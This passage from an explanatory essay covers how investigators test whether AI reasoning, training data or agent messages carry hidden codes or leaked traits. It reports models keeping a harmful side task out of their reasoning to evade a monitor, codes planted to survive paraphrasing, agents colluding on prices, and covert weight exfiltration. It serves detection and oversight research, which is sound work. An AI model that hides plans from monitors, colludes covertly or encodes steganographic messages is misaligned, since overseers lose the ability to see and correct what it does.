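The simplest test would be to paraphrase a model's reasoning halfway through and let it continue, but the model may do worse just because the text no longer looks like its own. In 2025 Fabien Roger introduced a test that avoids this problem by training new models. As Anwar and colleagues describe it, the investigator collects correct reasoning from a model trained with reinforcement learning and has another model paraphrase it. The investigator then fine-tunes two copies of the base model (the version from before reinforcement learning), one on the original reasoning and the other on the paraphrases. If the original wording contained a useful code, the copy trained on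 paraphrases should do worse on new problems.

Roger tried this with 10,000 solutions to math problems from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the two students did almost equally well. Students that wrote no reasoning, or that only counted to 3,000 before answering, did poorly. So the reasoning helped, but its exact wording seemed to matter little.

Anthropic has since included such checks in its safety reports. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 has a section on ruling out encoded content in the model's reasoning. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a repeat of Roger's test with 11,000 mathematics transcripts and a newer paraphraser that copied fewer long passages from the original. The two student models performed very similarly on AIME 2025, an American school mathematics competition. Anthropic concluded that people can probably understand most of the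 information the model uses in its reasoning on mathematics.

The conclusion applies only to mathematics without tools. Because the test was expensive, Anthropic also ran it on a version of the model from before training ended but after most of the reinforcement learning. Anthropic expects that a code would emerge gradually, so it would already have begun to show in that version.

Paraphrasing also can't reveal what a model leaves out of its reasoning. In another test in the same report, researchers told models to complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. Opus 4.5 mentioned the side task in its reasoning 74 per cent of the time, and Opus 4.6 only 26 per cent. A model that keeps a plan out of its reasoning gives the paraphraser nothing to remove, so it could easily pass Roger's test.

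### When the two students do equally well

Anwar and colleagues point out that both results of the test are ambiguous, as Roger had acknowledged. If the students do equally well, it could mean that there was no code, that the code survived the paraphrase and reached both students, or that neither student learned to use it from a limited number of examples.

Schulz's results make this last possibility more plausible, since models took much longer to learn to reason in hidden text than to hide values they were given. A student trained briefly on another model's reasoning could easily ignore a code that the original model relied on. Comparing the students with the original model would also help. If the student trained on paraphrases did as well as the original model, the original model wouldn't need a code to solve those problems.

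A paraphraser may also break only part of a code. Suppose it removes a fifth of the hidden information, and the student trained on paraphrases scores one percentage point lower. If performance falls in proportion to the information lost, removing the whole code could lower the score by five points. A small difference is reassuring only if the paraphraser changed most of the features that could carry a code.

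A large difference can also have innocent explanations. The paraphraser may have deleted legitimate reasoning steps or written in a style that is harder for the base model to learn.

Anwar and colleagues tested how serious these problems are by planting six codes in summaries of loan applications. Two were in the formatting, two in the wording and two in the meaning, such as whether the summary interpreted the same facts favourably or unfavourably. Each code revealed the applicant's nationality, which determined the correct decision. A model that could read the code decided every case correctly from the original summaries, whereas a model that used only the applicant's finances could be right about 70 per cent of the time.

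The researchers then tried two paraphrasers. The mild one used instructions adapted from Roger's test, while the aggressive one was instructed to disrupt every possible code while preserving the content.

| Where the code was | Correct decisions after mild paraphrasing | Correct decisions after aggressive paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 96% and 100% | 61% and 74% |
| Wording | 50% and 84% | 38% and 52% |
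| Meaning | 100% and 100% | 95% and 100% |

The mild paraphraser fully disrupted only one of the six codes. Even the formatting codes survived it, although a person could have removed them in seconds. The aggressive paraphraser worked much better against codes in formatting and wording, but codes in the meaning survived both paraphrasers. A faithful paraphrase has to preserve those codes because they are part of what the text says.

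The aggressive paraphraser also damaged the content of 16 per cent of the summaries the researchers checked. In one, it relabelled annual expenses as monthly without changing the figure, which made them twelve times as high. More often, it replaced exact figures with vague phrases, which removed reasons to reject an applicant. When a model judged summaries that contained no code, its accuracy on applications it should have rejected fell from 67 to 59 per cent after aggressive paraphrasing. An investigator who saw only that fall might think the paraphraser had destroyed a code.

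These results don't show that Anthropic's test missed anything. Anwar and colleagues trained their models to use simple codes, and a code that developed during reinforcement learning might be messier and easier to disrupt. Loan summaries also leave more choice about what to include than mathematical solutions do, though the choice of which method to try first in a solution could also convey information.

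The steganographic gap, which compares how much a text helps the receiver with how much it helps the sentinel, which didn't know the code, was positive for all six codes. For one of the formatting codes, the gap was too large at first because the summaries' style was unfamiliar to the sentinel and it did badly on them. Its accuracy rose from 48 to 65 per cent when the researchers had it paraphrase each summary before deciding.

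### A paraphraser that explains the code

A paraphraser can close the steganographic gap either by making the text less useful to the receiver or by making it more useful to the sentinel. In the coin task, reasoning that contained four codewords raised the receiver's accuracy by 52 percentage points, but raised the accuracy of a sentinel without the code by only about 4. If a paraphraser deleted the codewords, the receiver's gain might fall to about 4 points too, which would close the gap but leave the reasoning nearly useless. If it replaced them with "heads" and "tails", the sentinel's gain could rise to 52 points, and anyone could follow the reasoning.

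Anwar and colleagues trained a paraphraser to close the gap between how useful the reasoning is to the receiver and how useful it is to the sentinel. They used reinforcement learning on a small Qwen model, rewarding paraphrases with a small gap and penalising those that changed the receiver's answer. For comparison, they trained another paraphraser with the same penalty, but rewarded it for correct answers instead of a small gap. Only the first paraphraser made the reasoning much more useful to the sentinel while keeping it useful to the receiver, and it nearly eliminated the gap.

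This kind of paraphraser would help a monitor more than an ordinary one, which may destroy a code without revealing that it existed. On its own, though, this kind would be a poor defence against collusion. It preserves the receiver's answers, so a secret plan would still reach the accomplice. To stop the plan, someone would have to read the translation and intervene. Training the paraphraser also requires access to the suspected receiver and a set of problems with known answers. The experiment used four codewords that the researchers already knew, so it is unclear how well the method would work on an unfamiliar code.

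### Paraphrasing data that leak a trait

Cloud and colleagues warned that filtering may fail to remove a leaked trait even in principle, because the signal seems to lie in subtle statistical patterns rather than explicit content. Filtering discards some examples and leaves the rest as the teacher wrote them. Paraphrasing has a better chance of removing the trait because it replaces the patterns in every example.

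A list of numbers can't be paraphrased, but a researcher can shuffle it. Hadley and Gultepe report that shuffling the numbers, as Cloud's group did, and paraphrasing, as Schrodi's group did, both destroy the subliminal signal. This fits the evidence about divergence tokens, the rare positions where teachers with different favourites would make different choices, because the paraphraser makes most of the choices in a paraphrased text.

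Hadley and Gultepe suggest a more general reason. They compare the teacher to a random network, where a dataset only slightly different from the teacher's might correspond to a completely different trait. Even a small alteration could therefore erase the original trait.

That may overstate how fragile the signal is, since Tang's Pythia students still picked up much of the trait from random numbers that matched the teacher's number frequencies. Shuffling also preserves those frequencies, so it may fail to remove a trait from some models' data. A developer who wants to rely on shuffling should train a student on the shuffled data and check whether it picks up the trait.

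The choice of paraphraser also matters, because the student learns from the paraphraser's wording, which in effect makes the paraphraser its new teacher. If a teacher with a preference for owls paraphrased its own answers, the new wording could carry the same preference. A paraphraser that shares the student's starting weights could pass on a trait of its own. A model from an unrelated family would be less likely to do so, since subliminal learning between unrelated models is weak.

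Leakage through ordinary prose is harder to remove. Draganov and colleagues found that ordinary prose still carried a sentiment after another model paraphrased it. We would expect this from subtle generalisation, where the cues have the same associations for many models. If a teacher describes winter as "a grey, tweed cloak", a paraphraser might write "a cloak of grey tweed", which suggests Britain just as strongly.

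### Wording and meaning, but not intention

Both deliberate and incidental signals can survive a paraphrase, and both can disappear.

| | Deliberate | Incidental |
|---|---|---|
| Lost in the paraphrase | A password in the first letters of an answer's sentences | A teacher's love of owls, carried by patterns in its choice of words that affect only its copies |
| Kept in the paraphrase | An agent's warning to an accomplice, conveyed by which example it chooses | A teacher's unnoticed liking for Britain, carried by the images and topics in its prose |

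The row a signal belongs in shows whether it depends on the wording or the meaning, but identifying the right row takes some care. A signal that survives paraphrasing may be in the meaning, or the paraphraser may have been too mild. The investigator can check by planting a simple wording code in some of the texts and seeing whether the paraphraser destroys it. A signal that disappears may have been in the wording, or the paraphraser may have damaged the content. To check for damage, the investigator can see whether facts stated openly in the text survive.

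A paraphraser works only with the text, so its effect doesn't depend on whether a signal was put there deliberately. If a saboteur and a careless developer published exactly the same dataset, paraphrasing would affect both copies in the same way, however good the paraphraser was.

A signal that disappears under paraphrasing is not necessarily deliberate. Secret codes often depend on exact words, but unplanned leakage can be just as fragile, as when one model passes a preference for owls to another through number sequences. A deliberate signal may also survive, because a saboteur who expects developers to paraphrase their data has a good reason to put the signal in the meaning, where it is more likely to last.

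## Faced with a suspicious dataset or transcript, how could one tell which it is?

No single test, including paraphrasing, can show whether anyone meant to send a signal. An investigator has to combine several tests, as two invented cases illustrate.

In the first case, a developer buys 10,000 number sequences written by another company's model and fine-tunes its own model on them. The fine-tuned model then recommends laptops from Corvane, an imaginary manufacturer, in 22 per cent of its answers to shopping questions, up from 8 per cent.

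In the second, two rival cable makers each use an AI agent to buy copper at a weekly auction. The agents write to each other about sharing lorries. Over 200 auctions, their bids rise and fall together and stay oddly low.

The investigator could ask five questions, starting with whether there is anything to explain.

| Question | "Yes" makes more likely | "No" makes more likely | Innocent explanation that remains |
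|---|---|---|---|
| Is there an effect beyond a clean control? | A signal of some kind | Chance, ordinary training or market conditions | The sender leaks a trait without knowing it |
| Does the signal vary with the sender's private information? | A message | A leaked disposition | Private information can affect a writer's tone |
| Can a receiver use it at once? | A message, or cues in readable prose | Trait leakage | Ordinary wording can sway a reader |
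| Can an unrelated model use it? | Readable cues, or an easily guessed code | A private code, or shared starting weights | Copies of a model share habits without agreeing on anything |
| Does it change with the receiver, the reward or what the sender knows about the receiver? | Planned or selected encoding | A by-product | A new prompt can change the text for unrelated reasons |

### Is there anything to explain?

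The developer needs to know how often students recommend Corvane after training on clean lists in the same format, preferably from the same teacher without the preference. One clean dataset isn't enough, because Nief and colleagues found that results vary from one dataset to the next. Suppose the developer trains a student on each of 20 clean datasets, and these students recommend Corvane between 5 and 13 per cent of the time. If the purchased dataset were also clean, its student would have a 1 in 21 chance of recommending Corvane most often.

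That figure applies only if the developer suspected Corvane before looking. If it checked 50 laptop makers, it should expect two or three to come top by chance. The best remedy is to get a second batch from the same teacher and test it for Corvane alone.

Finding no effect can also mislead, because the result depends on the system prompt. The wolf-trained students in Nief's experiment named wolves up to 50.4 per cent of the time, depending on the LoRA rank, when training and testing both used the standard Qwen prompt. Replacing "Qwen" with "Claude" in the prompt raised the maximum to 75.8 per cent. With a gibberish prompt, the maximum was 10.8 per cent, barely above the original model's 8.9 per cent, so an investigator who tried only that prompt would have cleared the data.

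The copper agents both see the same market price, so their bids would move together to some extent even without messages. As a control, the investigator can rerun the auctions in a simulation with the messages blocked or replaced by messages from another week.

The bids may stay low even then. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents act as rival sellers for 300 rounds. The agents saw each other's prices but had no other way to communicate, and they were told to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion. They quickly settled on prices above the competitive level. The researchers found similar results with GPT-5.2, and in auctions where the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. If the copper bids stay low without messages, a code in the messages isn't needed to explain them, although the copper sellers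 may still be losing money.

### A message or a habit?

A hidden message must vary with the information it carries. To test for this, the investigator can give copies of one copper agent different spending limits, much as Westphal's group planted secrets in prompts, and check whether the wording of the lorry messages predicts the limit. Shuffling the limits among the messages shows how well a predictor would do by chance. Even a strong result may be innocent, because an agent with a generous budget may write in a more relaxed way.

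A leaked preference for Corvane, by contrast, should push students in the same direction whatever the teacher writes. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* uses this to find a trait without knowing what it is. The method fine-tunes the same base model separately on several of the teacher's datasets, which might contain numbers, code and stories, and records how each one changes the weights. It then calculates the direction

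û ∝ S⁻¹ Δ̄

where Δ̄ is the average change in the weights and S is a matrix that records how much the changes vary between datasets.

Suppose four datasets move the weights by 6, 1, 9 and 4 in a direction that represents skill, and by 1.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.1 in a direction that represents liking Corvane. The averages are 5 and 1, so the average change mostly reflects skill, but the variances are 8.5 and 0.01. Because the two sets are uncorrelated, the method divides each average by its variance, which gives about 0.6 for skill and 100 for Corvane. The developer can then exaggerate the resulting direction to see what the model starts talking about, or remove it. In tests on Qwen2.5-7B, the method recovered teachers' favourite animals, and removing the direction suppressed the preference with almost no loss of skill.

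The method always returns some direction, even when there is no trait to find. It also assumes that the trait affects every dataset in much the same way, which may not be true. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, had misaligned teachers write stories, code and mathematics solutions under prompts that stated a social stereotype. They filtered out every reference they could find to the group concerned. Training on the stories made students more prejudiced, the code had a smaller effect, and the mathematics had no meaningful effect. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* argues that a trait passed on so unevenly is less of a threat. That may be true of some traits, but a prejudice that a model picks up only from stories could still do harm.

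Even if the signal is constant, the company that sold the number lists may have planted it deliberately, because someone who wanted to promote Corvane would plant that sort of preference.

### Who can use it, and when?

The developer can put the number lists in the prompt of a model that hasn't been trained on them and ask it about laptops. Hadley and Gultepe note that in Cloud's experiments, this didn't reveal the trait even with thousands of examples. If the preference for Corvane appears only after training on the lists, it is much more likely to be a leaked trait than a message.

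An immediate effect is harder to interpret. In *Covert Influence Between Language Models*, Shah, Chooi and colleagues had Gemma write 100 neutral system prompts. Separately, they had a Claude model write 100 two-way choices, such as whether a company should buy cloud computing from Amazon or Google. Another model discarded any prompt that seemed to favour one of the options. With the most effective remaining prompt for each choice, Gemma picked its less popular option 58 per cent of the time on average, up from 3 per cent. When one prompt asked for a warm, empathetic counsellor who favoured growth and innovation, Gemma chose Google in all 25 attempts, compared with none of 25 without the prompt.

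Gemma had no information about the choice between Amazon and Google when it wrote that prompt, so the effect was accidental, and the researchers found it by searching. A friendly message about lorries could likewise affect the other agent's bid without containing a code.

The next step is to give the lorry messages to a sentinel from another model family and ask both it and the partner to predict the next bid. If the messages improve both models' predictions equally, they probably contain cues that anyone could use. If they improve only the partner's, the two agents may be using a private code, or they may just process the messages similarly.

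Shah and colleagues show that a model can influence a copy of itself without an agreed code, because the two think alike. They told a model to love a particular word, such as "duty", and to write a general system prompt that didn't mention it. A copy of the model then read the prompt and chose among four words. For 90 per cent of the 40 words, at least one model influenced its own copy more than most other models. A positive steganographic gap therefore doesn't prove that the models agreed on a code. The gap can also be misleading if the sentinel already favours the word. In one trial, a sentinel chose "village" every time without the prompt, so it had no room to improve and looked as if it couldn't read the signal. The investigator should check the sentinel's choices without the prompt before trusting the gap.

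For the number lists, the equivalent test is to train a student from an unrelated base model. Shah and colleagues found no such transfer between two sizes of Qwen, even with numbers chosen for their high influence scores. Cho and colleagues also saw weaker transfer between families. Mistral students' scores on their prejudice scale rose by 19.3 points after training on data from a Mistral teacher, but by only 6.6 points after training on data from a Llama teacher. The corresponding changes for OLMo students were +13.5 and −2.7 points.

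If only copies of the teacher's base model come to prefer Corvane, subliminal learning is the likely mechanism, whether or not anyone caused it on purpose.

### Changing the receiver and the reward

The investigator can next test whether the pattern persists when the agent has nothing to gain from communicating. In a copy of the copper simulation, the investigator could replace the partner with an agent that ignores messages, or change the instructions to say that a filter will delete every message. If the agent's wording stops reflecting its spending limit once it believes nobody will read the messages, planned encoding becomes more likely. If the wording still reflects the limit, the pattern is probably a by-product or a selected code. Retraining the agent without any reward for the partner's success could distinguish between those two.

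Fish and colleagues used a similar method to find out why their sellers kept prices high. They reset each run to an early round and replaced an agent's written plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices than it had with its own plan. The copper investigator could replace one lorry message with another that the sender wrote when it had a much higher limit, and see whether the partner's bid changes.

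Any new instruction may change what an agent writes, even one unrelated to the receiver, so the investigator should also try an irrelevant sentence of the same length. An agent might behave better than usual if it suspects a test.

If the seller of the number lists cooperates, the developer can send the seller's teacher model three versions of the same request, telling it that the lists will be used to train a copy of it, used to train an unrelated model, or deleted. If all three sets of lists make students favor Corvane equally, the teacher probably isn't trying to influence a particular recipient. But the test can't detect whether a person chose among the lists after the teacher wrote them.

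### Chosen data can look like chance

Suppose the seller had the teacher write a million lists and kept the 10,000 that promoted Corvane most. Because the teacher wrote all of them, an honest seller could in principle get the same 10,000 by luck. The two files would be identical, so no analysis of the file alone could show whether the seller had selected the lists.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, face the same difficulty in detecting attackers who smuggle a model's weights out in its replies. Their defence reruns the model with the same random seed and checks whether it would have written the same text. They warn that an attacker who can choose the seed can send information through replies that look like ordinary randomness. They say the aim of such detection is to find what deserves investigation, "not to prove intent".

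An honest seller and a dishonest one could produce identical files, but a file with high influence scores for Corvane is much less likely to come from the honest seller. The developer could have the same teacher write fresh lists under the same settings and compare their scores with those of the purchased lists. If the purchased lists score higher on average, someone may have selected them. This test is an inference from how selection works, and nobody seems to have published a trial of it.

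Suppose the fresh scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0.010 and a standard deviation of 0.050. With 10,000 lists in each set, the two averages would typically differ by about 0.0007 by chance. If the seller had kept only the higher-scoring half of its lists, the average of those lists would be about 0.050. Discarding just the lowest-scoring 5 per cent would raise the average by about 0.005, more than seven times the typical chance difference.

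The test is so sensitive that an ordinary filter could set it off. For example, a program that removes repetitive lists may happen to remove low-scoring ones. The developer should apply the seller's filter to the fresh lists before comparing them with the purchased ones. It could also use a more general test, such as the one in *Model Equality Testing* (2024), which checks whether a set of outputs came from a particular reference model. If the purchased lists differ from the fresh ones in many ways unrelated to Corvane, the seller probably used a different model, setting or filter. Selection is more likely if they differ mainly in their influence scores.

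The nearest published test comes from Cho and colleagues, who scored each dataset in a similar way for a stereotype and compared the result with its scores for 20 harmless sentences of the same form, such as "Volcanoes are inherently powerful and unpredictable". The test flagged 15 of 24 biased datasets and none of 12 neutral ones. It worked only when a model scored data from its own family, because scoring another family's data produced false alarms. The investigator must also know which stereotype to look for. A positive result suggests that a teacher wrote the data under a prompt stating the stereotype, whether or not anyone then selected among its outputs.

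Training students on the data can also help, since high-scoring lists pass on a trait more strongly. In experiments by Shah and colleagues, selecting these lists even transferred preferences for elephants and dogs, which had previously failed to transfer, while the lowest-scoring lists had almost no effect for most animals. If students develop a preference for Corvane when trained on the purchased batch but not on several fresh batches from the teacher, it is more plausible that someone selected the purchased lists.

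### How much does a positive test prove?

Suppose one in 1,000 pairs of purchasing agents hides a deal in its messages. A test for a steganographic gap is positive for 80 per cent of colluding pairs and, because of shared habits and weak sentinels, for 5 per cent of honest ones. These numbers are only illustrative, and the real ones are unknown. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a pair with a positive result is colluding is

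(0.001 × 0.8) / (0.001 × 0.8 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.016

or about 1.6 per cent. Among 100,000 pairs, the test would catch 80 of the 100 colluding pairs but also flag about 5,000 honest ones. A positive result makes collusion 16 times as likely as before, yet the pair is still almost certainly honest.

A second test can help a lot. Suppose that in 60 per cent of colluding pairs and 2 per cent of honest ones, the messages stop reflecting the spending limits when the agents believe nobody will read them. If the pair being tested shows this change, the probability of collusion rises to about 32 per cent. This assumes that the two tests' errors are independent. If the same quirk of the model can cause errors in both, the second result adds much less evidence.

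The result also depends on the starting probability. If a credible tip-off had already raised it to 5 per cent, the first test alone would raise it to about 46 per cent. The low bids that drew attention to the pair are also evidence, but the investigator should count them only once.

### Parallel conduct and agreement

Competition law has long faced a similar problem. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade, but it doesn't forbid rivals from independently making the same decision. Two petrol stations may charge the same price simply because each can see the other's sign.

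In Bell Atlantic v. Twombly (2007), customers accused regional telephone companies of agreeing not to compete in one another's territories. The US Supreme Court ruled that parallel conduct alone wasn't enough for the case to go ahead, and that the complaint needed facts suggesting an agreement. Courts look for "plus factors", such as secret communication or decisions that would make little business sense unless the rivals had agreed.

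Investigators have good reason to be equally demanding with language models, because the agents studied by Fish and colleagues kept prices high without exchanging messages. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that sold several products divided the market between them. Low copper bids that move together are therefore only parallel conduct. The case would be stronger if the lorry messages revealed spending limits and the partner's bids depended on them. It would be stronger still if an agent repeatedly bid too little for copper its factory urgently needed.

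The legal precedent supports asking for more evidence, but not every hidden signal involves an agreement in the legal sense. Training could produce a selected code that coordinates two agents even though neither agent, nor anyone at either company, had planned it. The companies would still face questions about compliance. Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance," in a remark quoted by Fish and colleagues.

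### What to do next

If the preference for Corvane looks like a by-product, the developer can train a different base model on the same lists and check that the preference has gone, since number lists rarely transfer a trait between different base models. This would be less reliable for prose, which transfers traits between models more easily. If someone seems to have selected the lists to plant the preference, the developer should discard them and any student trained on them, because a seller who planted one preference may have planted others. The developer should also investigate the seller's prompts, filters and records.

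If the copper agents' code is a by-product, the companies should give them a simpler way to communicate, such as a form with fixed choices for the date, the warehouse and the number of lorries. If training rewarded the code, they should retrain the agents without that reward. If the encoding looks planned, they should suspend the agents and find out who set them up, since a person may have told them to collude.

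Rinberg and colleagues recommend escalating the response in stages. A company might first limit how much a suspicious system can send, then isolate and inspect it, and ask its users whether there is a legitimate explanation. Several related alarms would justify a full security investigation.

The developer can discard 10,000 number lists without knowing which explanation is right, because they are cheap to replace, and the cable makers can introduce fixed forms without proving wrongdoing. Accusing the seller or a rival company requires much stronger evidence. Until they have it, the developer and the cable makers should keep the original data, messages, model versions and random seeds so that someone can rerun the tests.
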